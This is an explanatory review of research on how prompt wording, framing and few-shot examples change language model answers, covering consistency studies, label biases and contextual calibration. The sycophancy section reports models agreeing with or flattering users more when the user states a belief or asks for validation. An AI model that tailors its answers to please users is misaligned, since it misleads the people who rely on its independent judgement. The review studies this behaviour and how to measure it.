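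In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of rewording to factual and belief-style questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge. The belief-style questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, run at temperature zero, had to choose one labelled option.

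For each item and kind of change, the researchers measured consistency as the share of variants that produced the most common answer. If six of eight variants produce "Agree", consistency is 0.75.

| Kind of change | Factual | Belief-style | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Format (spacing, separators, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels (such as 1, 2, 3 for A, B, C) | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
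| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Averaged over the seven kinds of change, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style ones.

To check whether chance could explain such differences, Kamal and colleagues fitted a generalized estimating equation, a regression that allows for correlation between answers to the same item. It predicts whether the answer to each variant matches the item's most common answer. They then used a Wald test to check whether all the coefficients in a group could be zero, in which case the test statistic would on average equal its degrees of freedom. The statistic was 588 with 30 degrees of freedom for the interaction between dataset and kind of change, and 617 with 18 for the interaction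 between model and kind of change. So the kinds of change that alter answers differ between datasets and between models, and a single robustness score for a model would hide this.

But the option-order figures look too low. Average consistency can't be below average accuracy, because an item's most common answer is at least as common as the right one. So a consistency of 0.485 means the models got at most 48.5% of the factual questions right when the options moved. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, by comparison, Gemma 2 reached 90% on ARC-Challenge. The software may have compared letters without translating them back into the options they stood for, which would make a model look inconsistent when it chose the same option in a new position. The paper describes such a translation for new labels, but for reordered options it mentions only tracking the correct answer, which belief questions don't have.

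Excluding changes in option order, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so belief-style questions still look less stable, but the gap is smaller. Part of the remaining gap may come from the answer scales, since a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer.

### Yes-or-no opinions

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer Yes, No or Neither.

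Consistency was about 90% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The gap was much clearer in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the answers to the original questions and the answers to the paraphrases, corrected for chance. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the first three models and 0.31 for the other two.

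Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the low kappas as greater sensitivity to wording, but a tendency to answer "Yes" could also produce them. If a model answered Yes to 90% of questions, two unrelated sets of its answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 87.5% would give a kappa of (0.875 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.31. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 agreed with each other 92.9% of the time, as expected if both nearly always answered Yes. Reversing the questions would test this explanation, because a model that really favours abolishing tuition fees should answer Yes to abolishing them and No to keeping them.

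Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable. One question asks whether higher education should be free to students. A paraphrase asks whether students should have the *right* to attend university without paying tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which could include rent. A person might support free tuition as a policy without considering it a right. Only one author checked the paraphrases, so it is not known whether other readers would have accepted them.

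A change of wording can also overturn a conclusion about a model's politics. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Political Compass results across languages. GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 2.125 points between two languages with the official questionnaire, but by −0.031 with a paraphrased version. Between Spanish and English, the paraphrases instead made a shift more evident. A negative economic shift was robust for only one of five models with the official wording, but for four with the paraphrases. Someone who used only one version of the questionnaire would have drawn conclusions about several models that the other version doesn't support.

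### Comparing a rewording with a repeat

Chance variation between runs is a particular problem for subjective questions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that more than half of the subjective queries in one test received inconsistent answers across five identical runs, even at a low temperature of 0.2, while answers to a mathematical task remained highly consistent.

To control for this, a tester can repeat the original prompt and measure how much the results change between repeats. Wording has an effect only if results change more between wordings than between repeats. The comparison has to use batches of the same size, because small batches differ more by chance. Suppose a model gives a dishonest reply half the time, and the tester runs each version of the prompt four times. Two batches of four replies to the *same* prompt will differ by 27 percentage points on average. A chart of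 the absolute change under each of 26 rewordings would then show many large changes even if none of the rewordings had any effect.

As in the tone experiments, repeating a test of honesty, persuasion or flattery can't make up for having too few test items. With only two or three base prompts, the tester learns little about other prompts. Extreme scores are also a problem, because rewording can barely raise the rate of lying in a scenario where the model nearly always lies, and can't lower it in one where the model never does.

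*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used the repeated-prompt control on 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values, such as continuing intensive care for a very premature baby or switching to comfort care. GPT-5.2 identified the phrases in each dilemma that expressed a value, such as a patient's wishes, and paraphrased them at five levels, from changing about 20% of the words to all of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered each version ten times.

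With unchanged text, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. With paraphrases, the average stayed below 9% at every level. Chandak and colleagues also wrote versions that reversed a value, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The share of changed decisions then rose sharply, which shows that the test can detect a change that ought to matter. Without the reversed versions, steady answers might only mean that the models were ignoring the phrases.

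The difference between paraphrases and repeats wasn't significant (p = 0.58), but this doesn't prove that paraphrasing has no effect. The comparison also seems to make the repeats look slightly more consistent than they are, since the same ten answers are apparently used both to define the usual choice and to count departures from it. If a model decided a case at random, about 34% of the repeats would depart from their own majority, compared with 50% of the answers to a paraphrase. A second set of repeats would give a fairer baseline.

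Models' concrete decisions may be less sensitive to prompt wording than their self-descriptions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that prompt wording moderately affected the values models reported holding, but had little effect in tasks where they made decisions based on a given value.

### When the wording tells the model what the user wants

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should give an independent view, is the clearest case of a safety-related behaviour that depends on phrasing. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and on statements with the same content. LLM judges found almost no sycophancy in the replies to questions, and scored the replies to statements 24 percentage points higher.

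Part of that gap arises because a plain question doesn't express an opinion for the model to agree with. The differences among the statements are better evidence, because every statement contains a claim the model could agree with. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement, and first-person wording produced more than "the user believes".

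The institute also found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than instructing it not to be sycophantic.

The apparent effect of a cue, such as a request for reassurance, could come from the particular words used to express it. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, checked this by testing two new wordings of each of three cues. They had already tested nine open models on statements containing unsupported assumptions and on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it agreed with the statement or sided with the poster. The table shows the change in the rate of sycophantic responses relative to a neutral prompt, in percentage points, on a subset of these items.

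| Cue | Statements, original cue | Statements, new wordings | Disputes, original cue | Disputes, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for validation | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| User expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| User asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

The effects of asking for validation or for an independent judgement hardly depended on the wording, so they probably come from the request itself. Distress had little effect on the statements in either form.

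Huang and colleagues also calculate an overall sensitivity score with the same pairwise comparison as ProSA, but they compare sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies instead of right and wrong answers. As they acknowledge, this score is less useful on its own because it doesn't show whether a model became more or less sycophantic. A model that becomes less sycophantic when a user asks for an independent judgement is doing what the user wants, but its score rises just as it would if the model had become more sycophantic.

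### Neutral paraphrases

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects from paraphrases that give no hint of what the user wants. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, describes situations in which a person or animal is safe but an object is about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Li and colleagues measure how often models choose the person or animal, but do not claim that this choice is wrong.

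For the paraphrase check, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once. Two other models rejected rewrites that changed the meaning, read unnaturally or barely differed from the original, which left 262. Four models answered each of these prompts four times.

| Model | Chose person or animal, original | Chose person or animal, paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
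| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All the intervals include zero. They are wide partly because Li and colleagues treated the 34 underlying situations, not the 262 prompts, as the independent units. This was sensible, since many prompts differ only in details such as the breed of dog. For the three chat models, the results make an average shift of ten points unlikely. For Jev, which returns structured choices instead of text, the results are compatible with a fall of more than 20 points.

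The check has limits even for the chat models. It used only one paraphrase per prompt, so it can't show how much results vary among paraphrases. Flips could also still cancel out in the average. Different LLM judges labelled the replies to the original and paraphrased prompts, which could hide a small shift or create a false one.

These results don't contradict the ones on sycophancy, because moving the dog to the end of the sentence gives the model no new information, whereas "I really need reassurance" reveals which answer the user is hoping for.

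### Framing in investment assessments

Framing changes a prompt's emphasis but not its facts, so it falls between a neutral paraphrase and an explicit request for a particular answer. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested whether framing affects models' financial judgements. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten scenarios such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance. In one scenario, the prompt presented the same annual figures as either 77% client retention or 23% churn, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

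Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on assessments of client retention and drawdown (the fall in an investment's value from its peak). An analyst's rating of the client base should be the same whether the question mentions retention or churn, particularly when the wording comes from a template that nobody chose for that client. Some change in tone would be understandable, since a colleague who chooses to mention churn may be hinting at a problem.

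Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce the effect. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative description worked best. A separate model that detected and rewrote biased prompts also helped in most cases. The institute takes these results as support for human oversight, but the benefit may come from the balanced prompt itself. If so, a template that always prints "77% retained, 23% lost" could work about as well without human review.

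The study tested only OpenAI models on hypothetical cases, so a firm that uses another provider would need to run its own comparison. It can do this fairly easily by taking real reports, swapping each percentage for its complement and checking which ratings change.

### What a claim about a model's values needs

Before running a test, the tester should decide which changes to the prompt ought to affect the answer. Reversing the relevant fact or value should change it, but a neutral paraphrase should not. For example, to support a claim that a model favours patients' autonomy, the tester needs many cases in which the model's choice is about as consistent across paraphrases as across repeated runs of the same prompt, and changes when the patient's wishes change.

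A claim about the model in general also needs tests in different contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries and pairs of outcomes. The models answered either a bare question or one set within a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Choices varied far more between these contexts than between paraphrases. The choices implied trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, and these shifted by a median factor of 2.47. All five models favoured richer countries more under the bare question than on average across contexts, so the bare question wasn't a neutral midpoint.

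System prompts can have a similar effect. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that the prompt "You are a tax accountant" moved models' answers to a worldview survey towards hierarchical authority but barely changed their ratings of whether the world is good or safe.

The claim should also specify the model version and reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its ProtectionBench replies with reasoning off, but in 6% with reasoning set to low. When Chandak and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 clinical cases.

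To infer a model's values from its choices, someone must decide which values each choice represents, even if the choices are perfectly consistent. Chandak and colleagues had physicians relabel which values each clinical option served, then recalculated the models' priorities from the same decisions. The top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of 12 models. A tester should therefore have several people label the options independently and check whether the conclusion holds despite their disagreements.

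To claim that phrasing doesn't matter, a tester needs to set the largest acceptable shift in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Three of the four models in the ProtectionBench check would pass with a limit of ten points in either direction, and none would pass with a limit of five.

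## Finding the cause: bias towards certain answers

When a new wording changes a model's answers, the right remedy depends on the cause. One cause is that a model can favour certain answers whatever the question is, and the wording of the prompt affects which ones. Zhao and colleagues found that this bias accounts for much of the instability in few-shot classification.

### The puzzle

The swing from 54.3% to 93.4% that Zhao and colleagues saw when they reordered four examples came from the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, on a collection of film reviews called SST-2. Neither more examples nor a larger model reliably removed the instability. On AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics, the standard deviation across sets of four examples was 8.3 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 10.9 for the version with 175 billion. (On SST-2 the larger model was much steadier, at 3.3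 points against 10.2.)

Adding an example could even lower accuracy. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort texts into 14 topics, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. A correct example should help a model that learns the task from it, so the drop suggested that the model was picking up something other than the task.

### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced the drop to *majority label bias*, a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. With a single example, that answer is the example's label, and the model often repeated it. It didn't always do so, since giving every input the same label would score about 7% on 14 equally common topics.

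The same bias appeared on LAMA, where the model completes factual sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the smaller model's answers repeated an answer from the examples, but the correct answer was among them for only 24.7% of the questions. Guessing may explain part of the excess, because a model that hasn't learned a birthplace may name a famous city, and famous cities are also more likely to appear in the examples.

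*Recency bias* is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three Positive film reviews were followed by one Negative review, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were Negative, so the last label had more influence than the majority label. (The paper prints this order as "P P N", evidently a misprint, since it also says that three quarters of the examples were Positive.) The LAMA results show a similar pattern.

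| Position of the example | Model gave this example's answer | This answer was correct | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 points |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 points |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 points |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 points |

The model gave the first example's answer 1.7 times as often as it should have, and the fourth example's answer 2.5 times as often. (The columns add up to more than 50.2% and 24.7%, presumably because examples in the same prompt can share an answer.) Guessing famous names wouldn't produce this difference between positions, though the figures come from only three sets of examples.

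*Common token bias* is a preference for words that are frequent in the model's training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common. Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a label name on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model predicted it. The prompts contained no examples, so the other two biases couldn't have affected the result. But with only 14 labels, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Some topics may also be easier to recognize than others. Renaming a topic without changing its texts would be a cleaner test.

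*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) classifies majority label bias and recency bias as contextual, because they come from the examples in the prompt, and common token bias as intrinsic to the model. A new set of examples changes the contextual biases, so a tester has to measure them again for each prompt.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, which comes from the length of the label name. The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so splitting a name into more tokens can change its score even if the meaning stays the same.

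### Whether newer models share them

The original evidence comes from GPT-3, but later tests found similar effects. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of majority label bias in a family of language models, using SST-2 with four examples in the prompt. The effect was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In a separate test without examples, all the models favoured the first option of a multiple-choice question, so a preference for the end of a prompt isn't universal.

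*BiasICL* (2025) reports majority label bias in commercial models that accept images. With the total number of examples in the prompt fixed, the number of skin lesions the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the number of examples labelled malignant.

Favoring the most common answer among the examples can be reasonable. If someone picks examples at random from a clinic's records and most are malignant, malignant lesions are probably common there, and a sensible reader would take that into account. It is a mistake when the balance of answers in the examples differs from that in the cases the model has to judge, as when Zhao and colleagues used prompts with mostly Positive reviews and a balanced test. Recency bias can't be justified in the same way, because the order of randomly arranged examples is unrelated to the next case.

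### The shifted threshold

Zhao and colleagues mainly argue that the three biases usually have the same effect, a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. In their example, one SST-2 prompt made the model assign high probabilities to Positive in general. The usual threshold of 0.5 for labelling a review Positive therefore mislabelled many negative reviews. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

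The model could evidently distinguish good reviews from bad ones, since no threshold can separate reviews that a model scores at random. The scores were in roughly the right order but too high. A probability of 0.68 is equivalent to odds of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1 to 1, so the bias can be modelled as multiplying the odds of Positive by 2.1 for every review. A review that would have a 40% probability of being Positive without the bias has odds of 0.67, which the bias raises to 1.4, or a probability of 59%. The usual rule labels this review Positive, while the higher threshold correctly labels it Negative.

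Bias towards certain answers also explains how a trivial change to a prompt can sharply lower a model's score. Zhao and colleagues' two-example prompt scored only 51.3% when the Negative example came last. If recency bias makes a model answer Negative almost every time, it will be right on about half of a balanced test, even if its probabilities still rank the reviews well. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to do the task.

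A plot of one prompt can't establish that biases "typically" work this way, but *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) supports the claim with 12 classification tasks and 12 models. It uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of label *y* for text *x* has two parts:

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*x* | *y*) describes how well the text fits the label, and P(*y*) describes how common the label is overall. The paper finds that the models' errors come mainly from P(*y*), while P(*x* | *y*) is usually good. Adjusting P(*y*) alone raised the average F1 score across classes by up to 27 points.

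Some cases can't be fixed by any threshold. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) illustrates one in which the model gives higher Positive scores to negative reviews than to positive ones. Moving the threshold raises accuracy only to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while a method that can also reverse the scores reaches 80%.

### What the shift leaves unexplained

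The shifted threshold explains the effects of label names, example order and class balance well, because each can favour one answer on every item. It can also explain part of a format's effect, especially if the format uses different label names.

Bias towards certain answers explains much less when someone rewords a question and the model answers in free text. For example, a general preference for one answer can't explain the wrong reply to Razavi and colleagues' question about the Nile, where replacing "city" with "geographical location" changed what the question seemed to ask for. Corrections for label bias are also hard to apply to such questions. As *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, they usually compare probabilities across a known list of labels, which a free-text question doesn't have.

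Zhao and colleagues' LAMA results suggest a similar limit, although each answer there is a single token. When the prompt contained no examples, correcting the estimated bias of the largest GPT-3 raised its accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1%. With four or eight examples, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, and the variation between sets of examples didn't shrink. Perhaps the examples had already shown the model what kind of answer to give, so its remaining errors came mostly from missing knowledge.

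### Competition between synonyms

A model can also choose a wrong option because it assigns more probability to a different wording of the correct answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. This leaves very little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher.

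Surface form competition often occurs together with common token bias, which depends on how frequent a listed answer is. Surface form competition instead depends on how much probability goes to unlisted answers with the same meaning.

Holtzman and colleagues propose to divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "because":

score(*y*) = P(*y* | question) / P(*y* | generic phrase)

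This method divides each answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question, then picks the answer with the highest result, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage. It was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. But the division corrects for both common words and synonyms, so better accuracy doesn't show which one was the problem.

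To isolate the effect of synonyms, Holtzman and colleagues turned questions around. In the original version, the model compares two endings for "The bar closed because": "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, it compares how well "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" lead to the same ending, "the bar closed", so different endings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" in the original version lowered the ending's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less likely, but in the flipped version the log-probability stayed at about −12.

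The competition is real, but the accuracy figures don't support the paper's conclusion that it was the main reason for low scores. Averaged over eight models, ordinary scoring reached 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the flipped ones, a gain of less than a point. The new scoring method reached 74.8% on the original questions. The two methods must tie on the flipped questions, because dividing both scores by the same number can't change which is higher. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the flipped sentences are less natural, which could have hidden some of the gain.

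Their method also did little to reduce prompt sensitivity. Across the 15 formats that Zhao and colleagues wrote for SST-2, it raised the average accuracy of all eight models, but the standard deviation also rose for seven of them. Some of that increase is expected, because many of the original scores were close to chance and had little room to vary.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when synonyms could change a model's answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. All other texts share the remaining 0.10, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, synonyms can't change the answer if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options.

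In tests of six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, listing the options with letters and including one solved example brought the total probability of the permitted answers close to 100% for every model. Surface form competition therefore can't explain much of the sensitivity that remains on ordinary lettered tests.

Shifting probability onto the permitted answers didn't reliably improve accuracy either. For GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, two of the models trained only to predict text, accuracy tended to be lower when the permitted answers held more of the probability. For the two strongest models, both trained to follow instructions, it tended to be higher, and Holtzman and colleagues' scoring method usually made these models less accurate. Listing the options probably helps a model use the right words, but it needs the question to pick the right option. On MMLU, showing the options without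 the question raised their total probability by 67 points on average but accuracy by only six.

### What examples teach

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied what a model gains from solved examples by corrupting one feature of the examples at a time. They tested six models, each with two ways of calculating the answer, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt.

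Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the usual way of calculating answers, and replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what the texts look like and how the prompt is laid out, and that the link between each text and its label matters little.

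This fits well with Zhao and colleagues' account. If models respond mostly to which labels appear and where, rather than making careful use of each pair of text and label, order can matter through recency bias alone, even if no sequence is easier to learn from than another. Min and colleagues also found that random labels did even less harm when they had the same balance as the real ones, as majority label bias would predict.

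But results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the question on 17 datasets and found that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J scored 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Wrong labels tended to matter least on tasks where the model was barely better than chance, so including those tasks makes labels look less important than they are. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels clearly hurt performance on almost every dataset when the examples resembled the question.

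Part of the 80 points may come from label bias. Hate speech datasets usually contain far more harmless posts than hateful ones, so making every label wrong means that most examples in the prompt are labelled hateful. A model with majority label bias will then apply that label to nearly every post. The same paper found that contextual calibration made models less sensitive to wrong labels, as one would expect if bias caused some of the damage. Min and colleagues wrote that using random labels "barely hurts" performance. The evidence suggests that this is true on average but not for every task, and that models do learn from the labels on some tasks.

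### Distance inside the model

Liu and Chu offer a more general explanation, which needs neither examples nor a list of labels. It starts from the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. If *a* and *b* are two wordings with internal states *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives

|log P(*y* | *b*) − log P(*y* | *a*)| ≲ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*ᵦ − *h*ₐ‖

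Here *g* is the gradient, which describes how quickly the log-probability of answer *y* changes with the internal state. The second factor is the distance between the two states. If either factor is close to zero, the two wordings give *y* nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu calculated both factors for 11 small models of at most four billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread prompts with the same meaning apart instead of grouping them.

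That comparison has two weaknesses. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every state to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 means they can't have done this for the language models, so the distance could grow simply because the numbers in later layers are larger. A high upper limit also doesn't show that the actual difference is large. Within each family, though, models with higher limits tended to score worse on ProSA's sensitivity index.

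They also tested the idea directly by copying the internal state from one wording into the other partway through the calculation. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the copying, so the right answer was about 12 times as likely under one wording as under the other. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the difference passes through these states. But a later copy leaves fewer steps in which the two calculations can diverge, so the trend would probably appear whatever made the states differ.

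The analysis is more useful for comparing types of rewording. In most cases, typing errors moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that typing errors do the most to break words into unfamiliar tokens. According to the paper's main text, rearranging a template moves the state further than replacing a word with a synonym, but this is reversed in an appendix.

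They also report that the template usually explains more of the variation in the raw score of the next token than the question does. This doesn't mean the template has more influence on the answer, because a template that adds the same amount to the scores of A, B, C and D doesn't change their relative probabilities.

### Telling the causes apart

These explanations can all be true of the same model, but each implies a prediction that a tester can check. The table also includes vague prompts, a cause that Pecher and colleagues studied.

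| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Reorder the examples or change their balance | Most changed answers move towards the same label |
| Surface form competition | List the options in the prompt | The effect disappears once the options hold nearly all the probability |
| Examples that teach the wrong thing | Replace the example texts but keep the labels and their order | Accuracy falls although the balance and order of labels are the same |
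| Distance between internal states | Compare typing errors with paraphrases | Typing errors change probabilities more, with no preferred answer |
| Vague prompt | Add a clear instruction and the permitted labels | Variants agree more, even without examples |

The check for label bias needs only the model's answers. Suppose reordering the examples changes the labels of 120 out of 1,000 reviews. If 110 of them go from Negative to Positive, a shifted threshold can explain nearly all of the change. If 60 go each way, it can't, because shifting a threshold changes labels in only one direction. The tester should count changes of label rather than changes between right and wrong, because a shift towards Positive corrects some answers and spoils others, so it may hardly affect accuracy.

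Inferring the cause from a remedy that works is riskier. Pecher and colleagues tested ten models on seven tasks and found that adding solved examples removed most of the sensitivity caused by vague prompts, about as effectively as calibration did. An example shows the model which labels to use, but it also changes the balance of labels in the prompt, so a steadier score afterwards is consistent with several of the causes in the table.

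## Correcting the bias with contextual calibration

If a bias multiplies the odds of one answer by the same factor on every input, a tester who knows the factor can easily undo it. With plenty of labelled reviews, the tester could find the factor by trying different thresholds, but people use few-shot prompts mainly when they have very little labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates the factor without labels by giving the model an input with nothing to classify and recording the probability it assigns to each answer.

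### The procedure

The tester keeps the prompt's format, examples and example order, and replaces only the text to be classified. Zhao and colleagues use three dummy inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" (a placeholder for a hidden word) and an empty string. For each one, the tester records the probability of every label name and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. Averaging over the three dummy inputs gives one number per label, and these numbers form the list *c*.

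The correction has the general form

*q* = softmax(*Wp* + *b*)

where *p* is the list of label probabilities for a real input, *W* is a matrix of weights and *b* is a list of constants. Finding good values for *W* and *b* normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead set

*W* = diag(*c*)⁻¹ and *b* = 0

Here diag(*c*) is a matrix with the averages on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse, *W*, divides each label's probability by that label's average for the dummy inputs, as *RBCorr* (2026) points out. The answer is the label with the largest result. The softmax doesn't change which result is largest, so software can leave it out.

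Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with one Negative and one Positive film review, and it gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. Suppose that, with the same prompt, GPT-3 gives a real review a 58% probability of being Positive.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy input | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Real review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Real review divided by dummy input | 0.939 | 1.099 |

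The answer changes from Positive to Negative because 58% is less than the probability the model gives Positive when there is no review. The correction raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It divides the odds of Positive by about 1.62 for every review, but this changes the answer only in close cases. A review with a 95% probability of being Positive, for example, drops only to 92%.

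The procedure takes three extra calls to the model per prompt, regardless of the number of reviews, but the tester has to repeat it after any edit to the prompt.

When the answer isn't one of a few labels, Zhao and colleagues correct the probabilities of all the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come first in the reply. They don't correct later tokens because, in their tasks, the first token nearly determined the rest. For these long lists, subtracting *c* from *p* worked better than dividing *p* by *c*. The subtractive version sets *W* to the identity matrix and *b* to −*c*.

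The likely reason is that dividing by a tiny number can give a huge result. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.6 for the real input and 0.01 for the dummy, while an irrelevant token has 0.00001 and 0.0000001. Division gives 60 and 100, so the irrelevant token scores higher. Subtraction gives 0.59 and about 0.00001. With only two labels whose probabilities add up to one, division and subtraction give the same threshold.

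### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets, the factual sentences of LAMA, and four tasks that require copying a detail from a sentence, such as the name of an airline. They used prompts with zero, one, four or eight examples. For each prompt size above zero, they drew five random sets of examples, without balancing the labels, and tested each set with and without the correction. The table shows selected results, with standard deviations across the five sets in brackets.

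| Dataset | Model | Examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 topics) | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| AGNews | GPT-3 175B | 4 | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 54.0% (4.3) | 82.0% (5.5) |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 95.6% (1.0) | 95.3% (0.7) |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
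| RTE | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 66.2% (5.8) | 65.5% (2.5) |
| CB (like RTE, with a third answer, "Neither") | GPT-2 | 0 | 44.6% | 17.9% |

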